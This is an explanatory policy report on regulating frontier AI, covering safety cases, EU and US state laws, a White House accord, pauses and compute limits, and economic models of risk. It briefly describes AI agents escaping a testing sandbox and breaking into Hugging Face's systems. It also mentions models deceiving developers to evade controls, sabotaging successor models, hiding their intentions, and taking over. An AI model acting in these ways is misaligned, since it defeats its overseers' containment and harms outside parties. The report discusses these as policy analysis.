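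The government also has to decide how much safety to require. In the example, requiring too much does fairly little harm. With the danger level k at 4, requiring twice the right amount of safety still yields 12.2, compared with 16.9 for the right amount and 8 without any policy. Failing to update the standard does more harm. If the government sets the right standard for k = 4 and the technology then becomes more dangerous, with k = 9, the old standard yields only 0.4, while an updated one would yield 5.5. An outdated cap does just as badly, since the best cap for k = 4 yields nothing at k = 9.

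### Rules, principles and safety cases

A fixed technical rule prescribes a practice, such as testing every model with a particular protocol before release. A principle sets an aim, such as keeping models secure, and a regulator judges whether a developer's practices achieve it. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must make this argument before going ahead. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

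A safety case for testing a model's hacking ability might start from the claim that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer would break this into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot leave the sandbox, that staff would notice if it did, and that they could stop it before it did serious damage. The developer would then present evidence for each claim, such as the results of its own engineers' attacks on the sandbox, and a reviewer would look for gaps in the case.

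The three approaches would have worked differently before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would have satisfied a rule that such tests must run in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet, because its agents got out through a flaw in another company's software. A regulator applying a principle could have found OpenAI's precautions inadequate, but probably only after the break-in. A safety case would have included the claim that agents could not leave the sandbox. The discovery on 5 July that someone or something had taken control of the other company's software would have undermined that claim, and OpenAI would have had to repair its argument before it resumed testing on 7 July. A reviewer who knew less than OpenAI might still have accepted the fixes.

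| Type of standard | Who needs to know what | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The regulator must know in advance which practice works | Quickly, when models or methods of attack change |
| Principle | The developer must find a good practice, and the regulator must be able to judge it | The wording lasts, but the regulator's expertise must keep up |
| Safety case | The developer must produce the evidence, and the reviewer must be able to find its gaps | Each case lapses when the model, its safeguards or its use changes |

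*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can encourage box-ticking. One of the recommendation's seven assumptions is that regulators have limited expertise and information. Another is that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Regulators with limited expertise could plausibly spot an obvious omission, such as a missing test, but they would probably find it harder to assess a new safeguard that only its inventors understand. This is presumably why the paper also calls for governments to build up expertise urgently.

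Vague duties can also meet political resistance. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the state's frontier AI law in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the law to resemble California's.

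A strict safety-case requirement comes close to a restriction, because it bans a model until somebody can show that the model is safe. No law described below requires developers to get a safety case approved before they train or release a model.

### The laws in force or signed by December 2026

The main binding standards for frontier developers come from the European Union and three American states. The White House accord is voluntary.

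| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Research and testing before a model reaches the market |
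| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Independent audits, any minimum level of safety |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers |
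| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California | Similar framework, yearly independent audit, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Any minimum level of safety |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | None | A common auditor or testing method |

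The EU law has the lowest compute threshold and the highest penalties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

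California lets developers write much of their own standard. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models and manages risks from using models internally. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

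Developers have only a narrow duty to report accidents. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no public estimate of the damage approaches $1 billion, so OpenAI may not have had to report it unless the agents' conduct met that exception. Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

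Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. From January 2027, large developers also need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate frontier models in the state, though the penalty for failing to file one is only $1,000 a day.

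New York has the best means of keeping its standard up to date. Its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Department of Technology will review the main definitions in that state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 let private organisations designated by the attorney general certify AI developers, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would weaken liability in the very cases where the certifier had missed a problem. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state.

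### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

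The accord covers models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, so its controls would apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with an order Trump issued in June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

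The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Until they are codified, a signatory can legally hire a lenient evaluator.

### Whether Congress will override the states

No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the beginning of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group,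 argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Like the state laws, it covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. In its original form, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have blocked much of what Illinois requires.

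On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set minimum standards and more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

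The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on state laws. But their 56 Senate seats are too few to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill. Courts might also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which would be difficult if the state law had stricter audits but looser reporting deadlines.

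### The cost for smaller firms

Standards tend to favour large firms because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.025 percent for one that earns $40 billion.

The state laws exempt developers with less revenue from the most expensive duties. This protects competition, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to legislate again.

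Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that differing state rules are particularly expensive for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers's example of conflicting rules came from online age checks. Frontier safety laws conflict much less. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and that a developer that reports an accident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

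The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of safety standards for a few frontier developers.

Even if standards drove some developers out of the market, AI might not become more dangerous, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors favours safety. But the remaining firms could charge customers more and would have more influence over their regulator.

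### Industry influence over the rules

Regulators learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies they regulate, which gives those companies a chance to shape the rules. California's legislation became weaker as it developed. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, SB 53 left out that bill's requirements for annual audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut models down completely, along with its 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties linked to the cost of compute. Amendments to SB 53 then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

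These changes all helped developers, but they don't prove that developers captured the process. Legislators may have considered the stricter rules premature or made concessions to win votes. Illinois also moved toward stricter rules when it adopted audits and the 72-hour deadline. In Utah, the known pressure came from the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a similar frontier AI bill passed a House committee there without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

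Industry influence may be harder to notice once a law is in force. California and Illinois ask developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord leaves its signatories to develop standards together. Developers know the technology best, but they have little reason to agree on a practice that would be expensive for all of them.

Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and could collect money for the fund in the same way.

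### Compliance on paper

California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The attorney general can easily prove a violation if a developer has committed to stopping any test within an hour of a serious warning, but almost anything the developer does will satisfy a commitment to "reviewing warnings appropriately".

Audits solve only part of this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Such an audit would expose a developer that ignores its own procedures. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Developers can also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and redact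 the published report.

Supporters of these laws can reply that published frameworks let customers, insurers and researchers compare developers, so a developer may be embarrassed to publish an unusually vague one. California and Illinois also prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a first stage that gathers evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

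That evidence will take time to arrive. California's first annual summary of critical incidents is due in 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. If an 18-month takeoff period, as in Gan's model, began in December 2026, it would end in mid-2028, possibly before the first audit reports appeared.

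## Limits on development and deployment

A restriction, unlike a safety standard, limits how far or how fast developers may advance. Governments can restrict development by stopping anyone from training more capable models for a time, or restrict deployment by reducing how many people may use the models that exist.

| Limit | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training | New, more capable models | Use of existing models, including inside the companies |
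| Cap on compute | Training or research above a set size | Progress from better algorithms |
| Lag on research models | Use of the newest models to build their successors | Research by people and by older models |
| Ban on release | Public access to a model | Testing and internal use |
| Ban on use in one sector | Use where the damage would be greatest | Use everywhere else |

Neither a ban on release nor a pause on training that began the same week would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was testing existing models internally.

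### State risk and step risk

According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in his book *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk". If criminals can use today's models to break into hospital computers, every further month with those models adds state risk. The first training run that produces a model able to hide what it is doing adds step risk.

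A climber on a slope with falling stones risks being hit while standing still, but rushing makes a fall on the next move more likely.

Suppose developers take T months to reach the next capability level. State risk adds δ to the cumulative hazard every month, and the step adds σ/T, so it is more dangerous when they hurry. The total is

H = δT + σ/T,

which is lowest at T = √(σ/δ). With the invented values δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.36, the safest pace is 6 months per level, and H is 0.12. Taking only 3 months raises H to 0.15, and taking 24 months raises it to about 0.26. If haste did not make the step more dangerous, the second term would be constant and slowing down would only prolong the exposure.

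*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) applies this reasoning to technology as a whole. It argues that once any risky technology exists, halting development is not safe. Faster development can lower the total risk because protective technologies arrive sooner and richer societies pay more for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains an earlier version of the argument, in which growth raises the annual risk for a while but reduces the number of dangerous years.

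Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Step risk sets an upper limit on that rate. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, but that faster growth adds risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Under the formula above, faster growth does add risk, because doubling the pace quadruples the monthly hazard from the step.

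This argument against limits on frontier AI is weaker than it may seem. The 2024 version of the paper considers faster progress in every sector, including vaccines and security software as well as AI. A cap on frontier training slows only AI, and the protective technologies continue without whatever help more capable AI would have given them. In the 2024 version, acceleration can also raise risk if policy fails badly enough. A race in which each developer ignores most of the danger may be such a failure.

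### How long to wait

Delay is more useful if safety research makes later steps less dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as

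(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 97 percent. Waiting may still be better than launching at once if p is falling. The table shows some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
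| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In each row with a wait, both waits end at the same level of risk. Under the model's equations, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent, compared with about 3 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year.

The 19 percent threshold is probably too high, even by Bostrom's own figures. A life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. If that rate stayed constant, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent would be 11 years instead of 8 months.

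The tolerance of risk is high mainly because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. For them, dying of old age is as final as dying in a catastrophe. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction far worse than the same number of ordinary deaths, and Bostrom notes that very long delays can then be justified. He leaves that analysis for future work and says his results do not by themselves imply a policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

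Bostrom's most useful result for policy is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of weaker ones. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. If developers can test the system as they go, the best plan is to launch sooner when it passes and wait longer when it fails.

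The case for limiting deployment rather than development depends on developers being able to contain a powerful system while they study it. OpenAI could not contain much weaker agents in July 2026. The leading developer must also be able to pause, which is harder if a rival is only a few months behind.

### Learning before adopting

Limits on use can give society time to find out how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

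Let μ be the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is not of that kind, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

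If η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back, the sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > μλη × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Sectors with little potential damage should therefore adopt the new technology first. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

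| Year | New technology grows 2.6 percent a year | New technology grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little of the total benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

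The example is illustrative, and it assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Some dangers of AI may appear only in use, and regulators would learn little about those under a complete ban. Acemoglu and Lensman mention early experiments in a few sectors as a question for future work. Bostrom assumes instead that most safety progress comes after researchers have the system, which is one reason he would move quickly in cases where Acemoglu and Lensman would wait.

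Companies ignore part of the damage AI could cause, so they adopt it too early. A tax could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies in that sector ignore. But setting these rates requires detailed knowledge of every sector, and a uniform tax generally cannot replace them.

Suppose AI-made disinformation on a social media platform could do 5 units of damage, with the platform bearing 1, while AI in hospitals could do 3 units, with the hospitals bearing 2. Society would be better off if hospitals adopted AI first. Without a tax, the platform adopts first because it has less to lose. A uniform tax delays both but doesn't change their order. It can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also suffer the most themselves.

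A temporary ban can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. In what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, sectors with low potential damage may adopt it freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that at least one such sandbox is better than no regulation if the sectors differ only in potential damage and companies in every sector ignore some of that damage. Adding a uniform tax generally improves the result further.

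### How much danger growth can justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones compared growth with extinction risk. In his simplest model, as summarized by Houlden, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by g a year but has a yearly chance m of killing everyone. Society should leave the AI on until a year of life is worth g/m times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose by dying.

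How fast it rises depends on a measure of risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At 2 or 3, the gains shrink so quickly that no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a fixed limit. With a 1 percent yearly risk, Jones's rule gives these results:

| Risk aversion | Best running time and total risk at 10 percent growth | The same at 30 percent growth |
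|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years, 33% | 80 years, 55% |
| 2 | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 5 years, 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 years, 2.4% | 2.6 years, 2.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, tripling the growth rate hardly changes how much risk is worth taking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds, in a related model, that when risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow.

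The rule also implies a level of risk above which society should not start running AI at all. Since the ratio is already 6, AI that brings 10 percent growth is not worth a yearly risk above about 1.7 percent. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months in Gan's race model corresponds to a hazard of about 0.92 a year, and justifying that would require growth of more than 500 percent a year. Society should accept more risk if AI also saves lives, because the lives saved would offset some of the expected deaths. It should accept less if the economy would keep growing without AI. In one of Houlden's cases, adding 2 percent growth outside the AI years cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

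Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause reduced welfare by around 0.4 percent because it delayed the benefits of growth. When risk aversion was low, it could raise welfare by up to 3.27 percent, because the AI then ran for much longer and each of those years was safer. On these assumptions, a pause that reduces risk only slightly is therefore hard to justify.

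### Four ways to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause then but wanted the option of one later.

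The AI Futures Project responded with four options for American law, which its *How to pace the US frontier* describes as tentative. The group had already called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. To impose one, the government could require developers to use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. This needs little preparation, but engineers could still make existing models more efficient.

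Under the second option, developers would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The minimum for customers would keep developers from responding to the safety requirement by racing harder, as developers did in Gan's model. Developers would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, because competitors would get any capability research that a developer passed off as safety research for free.

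The third option would let developers use only older AI models in their own research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would make it harder for a new model to sabotage the development of its successor. It would slow progress most if AI had begun to improve itself quickly and very little otherwise, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, it treats AI research as a high-damage sector in which developers must wait before using newer models.

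The last option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best of the four options if governments can do it well. A fixed split of compute provides most of its extra time when capabilities are low, while a risk ceiling slows developers when the danger is high and lets them go faster when they can show that it is low. A risk ceiling also rewards safer designs and better monitoring. But nobody can check the estimates against experience, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

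The proposed ceiling would still allow a high risk of AI takeover. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the ceiling lowers that risk from 75 percent under full-speed development to about 40 percent. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk a month, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months. A longer takeoff would therefore need a lower ceiling to keep the combined risk the same.

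The project's members agree that aggressive pacing should begin around when AI has fully automated software engineering. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would do much good now, but all support moderate trials now, such as a requirement to spend 5 to 20 percent of compute on published safety research.

### Restraint without a law

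Companies could also slow down voluntarily. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when any model fails. If only that model's developer paused, it would fall behind its competitors for having tested honestly.

OpenAI delayed training runs of its most advanced models only after the Hugging Face break-in, and no rival had to match the delay. In Gan's model, restraint by a single developer achieves far less than a rule that applies to all developers.

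The companies' leaders seem to understand this. Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that he discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the language of the employees' letter. Amodei warned in a June essay that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress, and in September he called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company gives up little by making such statements, so they are better evidence that its leaders would accept a rule binding everyone than that they would slow down without one.

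### What a pause costs

A pause delays the benefits of better models, including medical advances that might save many lives. The loss is smaller if the limit applies only to development, because people can go on using existing models. Under the AI Futures Project's first two options, customers could get more compute than before. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), lists 23 policies meant to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. One criterion for choosing them, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, was that they slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible.

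Compute can also accumulate during a pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may advance very quickly when the pause ends, and the step risk may be greater than if they had never stopped. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so developers would have four times as much after a year. If they then returned half of it to capability research, the same share as before the pause, that research would have four times its earlier compute. The regulator could avoid this jump by allowing only 12.5 percent at first, which would restore the amount of compute that research had before the pause. Better algorithms would still make that compute more productive, and the gradual return works only if the rule remains in force, since a collapse of the pause would make all the accumulated compute available at once.

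Bostrom also warns that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. Nobody may be able to prove that a new model is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might never lift the ban. Compute would accumulate during the ban, making it more frightening to lift every year, and people who opposed AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, would defend the ban. As training became cheaper, the government would have to watch more people to enforce it. An expiry date would make a permanent ban less likely, but the moratorium might then end before researchers had solved the problem that justified it.

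*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues against the more general claim that restraint is futile, noting that societies have slowed nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research despite their economic value. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any commercial incentive as unstoppable and any temporary delay as worthless, when both are matters of degree.

### The politics of a pause

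In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. He thinks such a bill could pass only with support from groups worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. Most of these groups have more influence than safety advocates, so the final law might leave out the parts that matter most for safety, such as limits on internal development.

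A pause could turn out worse than no pause. Leicht fears that if the United States paused alone, compute, money and talent would eventually move to countries with less democratic control over AI. He also expects moderate politicians to condemn the pause to look reasonable, which would discredit milder safety proposals too. He would start with transparency rules and independent assessment, then use what they reveal to design narrower measures.

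His argument is strongest against data-centre moratoriums, which restrict AI services for customers as well as dangerous research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof also rejects these moratoriums as a main instrument, along with six-month pauses in training. He would cap the total compute that companies use for research and tax research compute below the cap at progressive rates. The AI Futures Project's proposals also leave data centres and customer services in operation.

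*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that restraint involves serious trade-offs and that some versions could do more harm than good, but argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a short US pause would not necessarily give up the lead.

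Leicht's alternative also takes time, and a crisis could come first. Fist and colleagues favour preparing now partly because a backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, including broad bans on new data centres. They are unsure, however, how much automated research will speed up AI and how dangerous it will be. If they are right about the backlash, refusing to plan for a pause could make the kind of ban that Leicht fears more likely.

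## Setting a price, a quantity or a level of risk under uncertainty

A government that wants developers to take more care can charge them for carelessness and let them decide how to respond, or it can prescribe the amount of care. If it knew every cost and benefit, the choice would not matter, because it could set a charge that led developers to take the prescribed amount of care. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a charge or a prescribed amount does better when the government is unsure of the costs.

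### Weitzman's formula

Suppose a government wants a developer to test a model before release. Let q be the number of months of testing and q̂ the number that is best on average. Close to q̂,

marginal cost = p + θ + C''(q − q̂),

marginal benefit = p + B''(q − q̂).

C'' is positive because each further month costs more than the one before, and B'' is negative because each further month reveals fewer problems. θ is an unexpected change in the cost, with mean zero and variance σ². The developer learns θ, but the government has to choose its policy first.

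If the government requires q̂ months, the developer tests for q̂ months whatever the cost. If the government instead charges p for each month of testing the developer skips, the developer tests until its marginal cost equals p. Its testing time then differs from q̂ by

x = −θ/C''.

Society's gain from this difference is −θx + (B'' − C'')x²/2. Substituting for x gives θ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²), and the average of θ² is σ². The average advantage of the price over the quantity is therefore

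Δ = σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²).

The price is better if marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and the quantity is better if marginal benefit is steeper.

Suppose six months of testing is best on average and p is $100 million. Marginal cost rises by $10 million with each month, and is equally likely to be $30 million higher or lower than expected. Under the charge, the developer tests for three months if costs are high and nine if they are low. The table compares both policies with the best testing time for each cost.

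| Fall in marginal benefit per month | Best testing time if costs are high or low | Average loss if the government requires six months | Average loss with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.5 or 8.5 months | $37.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $30 million | 5.25 or 6.75 months | $11 million | $101 million |

The charge does $36 million better in the flat case, where the developer is right to respond strongly to its costs, but $90 million worse in the steep case, where the developer responds far too strongly.

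Uncertainty about the benefit affects the comparison only if it is related to uncertainty about the cost, as it may well be for frontier AI. If a model turns out more capable than expected, each month of delay costs the developer and its customers more, but testing may also prevent more harm. Suppose that in the flat case marginal benefit rises and falls with marginal cost, by the same $30 million. Six months is then always the best testing time, and the charge, which was $36 million better, becomes $54 million worse.

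A charge does better relative to a fixed amount when there are more developers, because those with low costs do more of the testing. If three developers with independent costs shared the testing in the steep case, the charge would do as well as the fixed amount. But this holds only if one developer's testing can replace another's, and extra care at one company does little to prevent a catastrophe that starts at a careless rival.

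Weitzman also warned that a price can go badly wrong more easily than a quantity. If marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the charge produces far too much or far too little of what the government wants. This warning is relevant to AI because nobody knows how strongly developers would respond to a charge. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that jurisdictions that affect one another should each still follow the original rule, provided their uncertainties are independent. That condition probably doesn't hold for AI, since a surprise would be likely to reach all of them at once.

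### Thresholds and permanent damage

A threshold at a known level makes the marginal benefit curve very steep. Weitzman's example is a river just polluted enough to be unfit for swimming, where a little more cleaning is worth a lot. If five months of testing would miss a fatal flaw in a model and six would find it, the government should require six.

An unknown threshold can have the opposite effect. Suppose the time needed to find the flaw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. Each month of testing then lowers the chance of missing the flaw by the same one-twelfth, so expected marginal benefit is flat and the formula favours a price. A worse catastrophe raises the benefit of every month equally, so marginal benefit stays flat. A catastrophe resembles the steep case only if people know roughly where the threshold is.

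The better argument for setting a quantity is that some damage is permanent. The formula covers the period until the government revises its policy. If a pollution charge is too low, the government can raise it the next year, and lower pollution in later years can offset some of the earlier excess. Nobody could correct a policy that had led to human extinction.

Too much testing, by contrast, delays benefits only until the government relaxes the rule. A regulator therefore has reason to wait for more evidence even when going ahead looks slightly better than stopping permanently. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "option value". A government could also start with a high charge and lower it later, but it could only learn how developers respond to the charge by watching them, and their first response might already be fatal.

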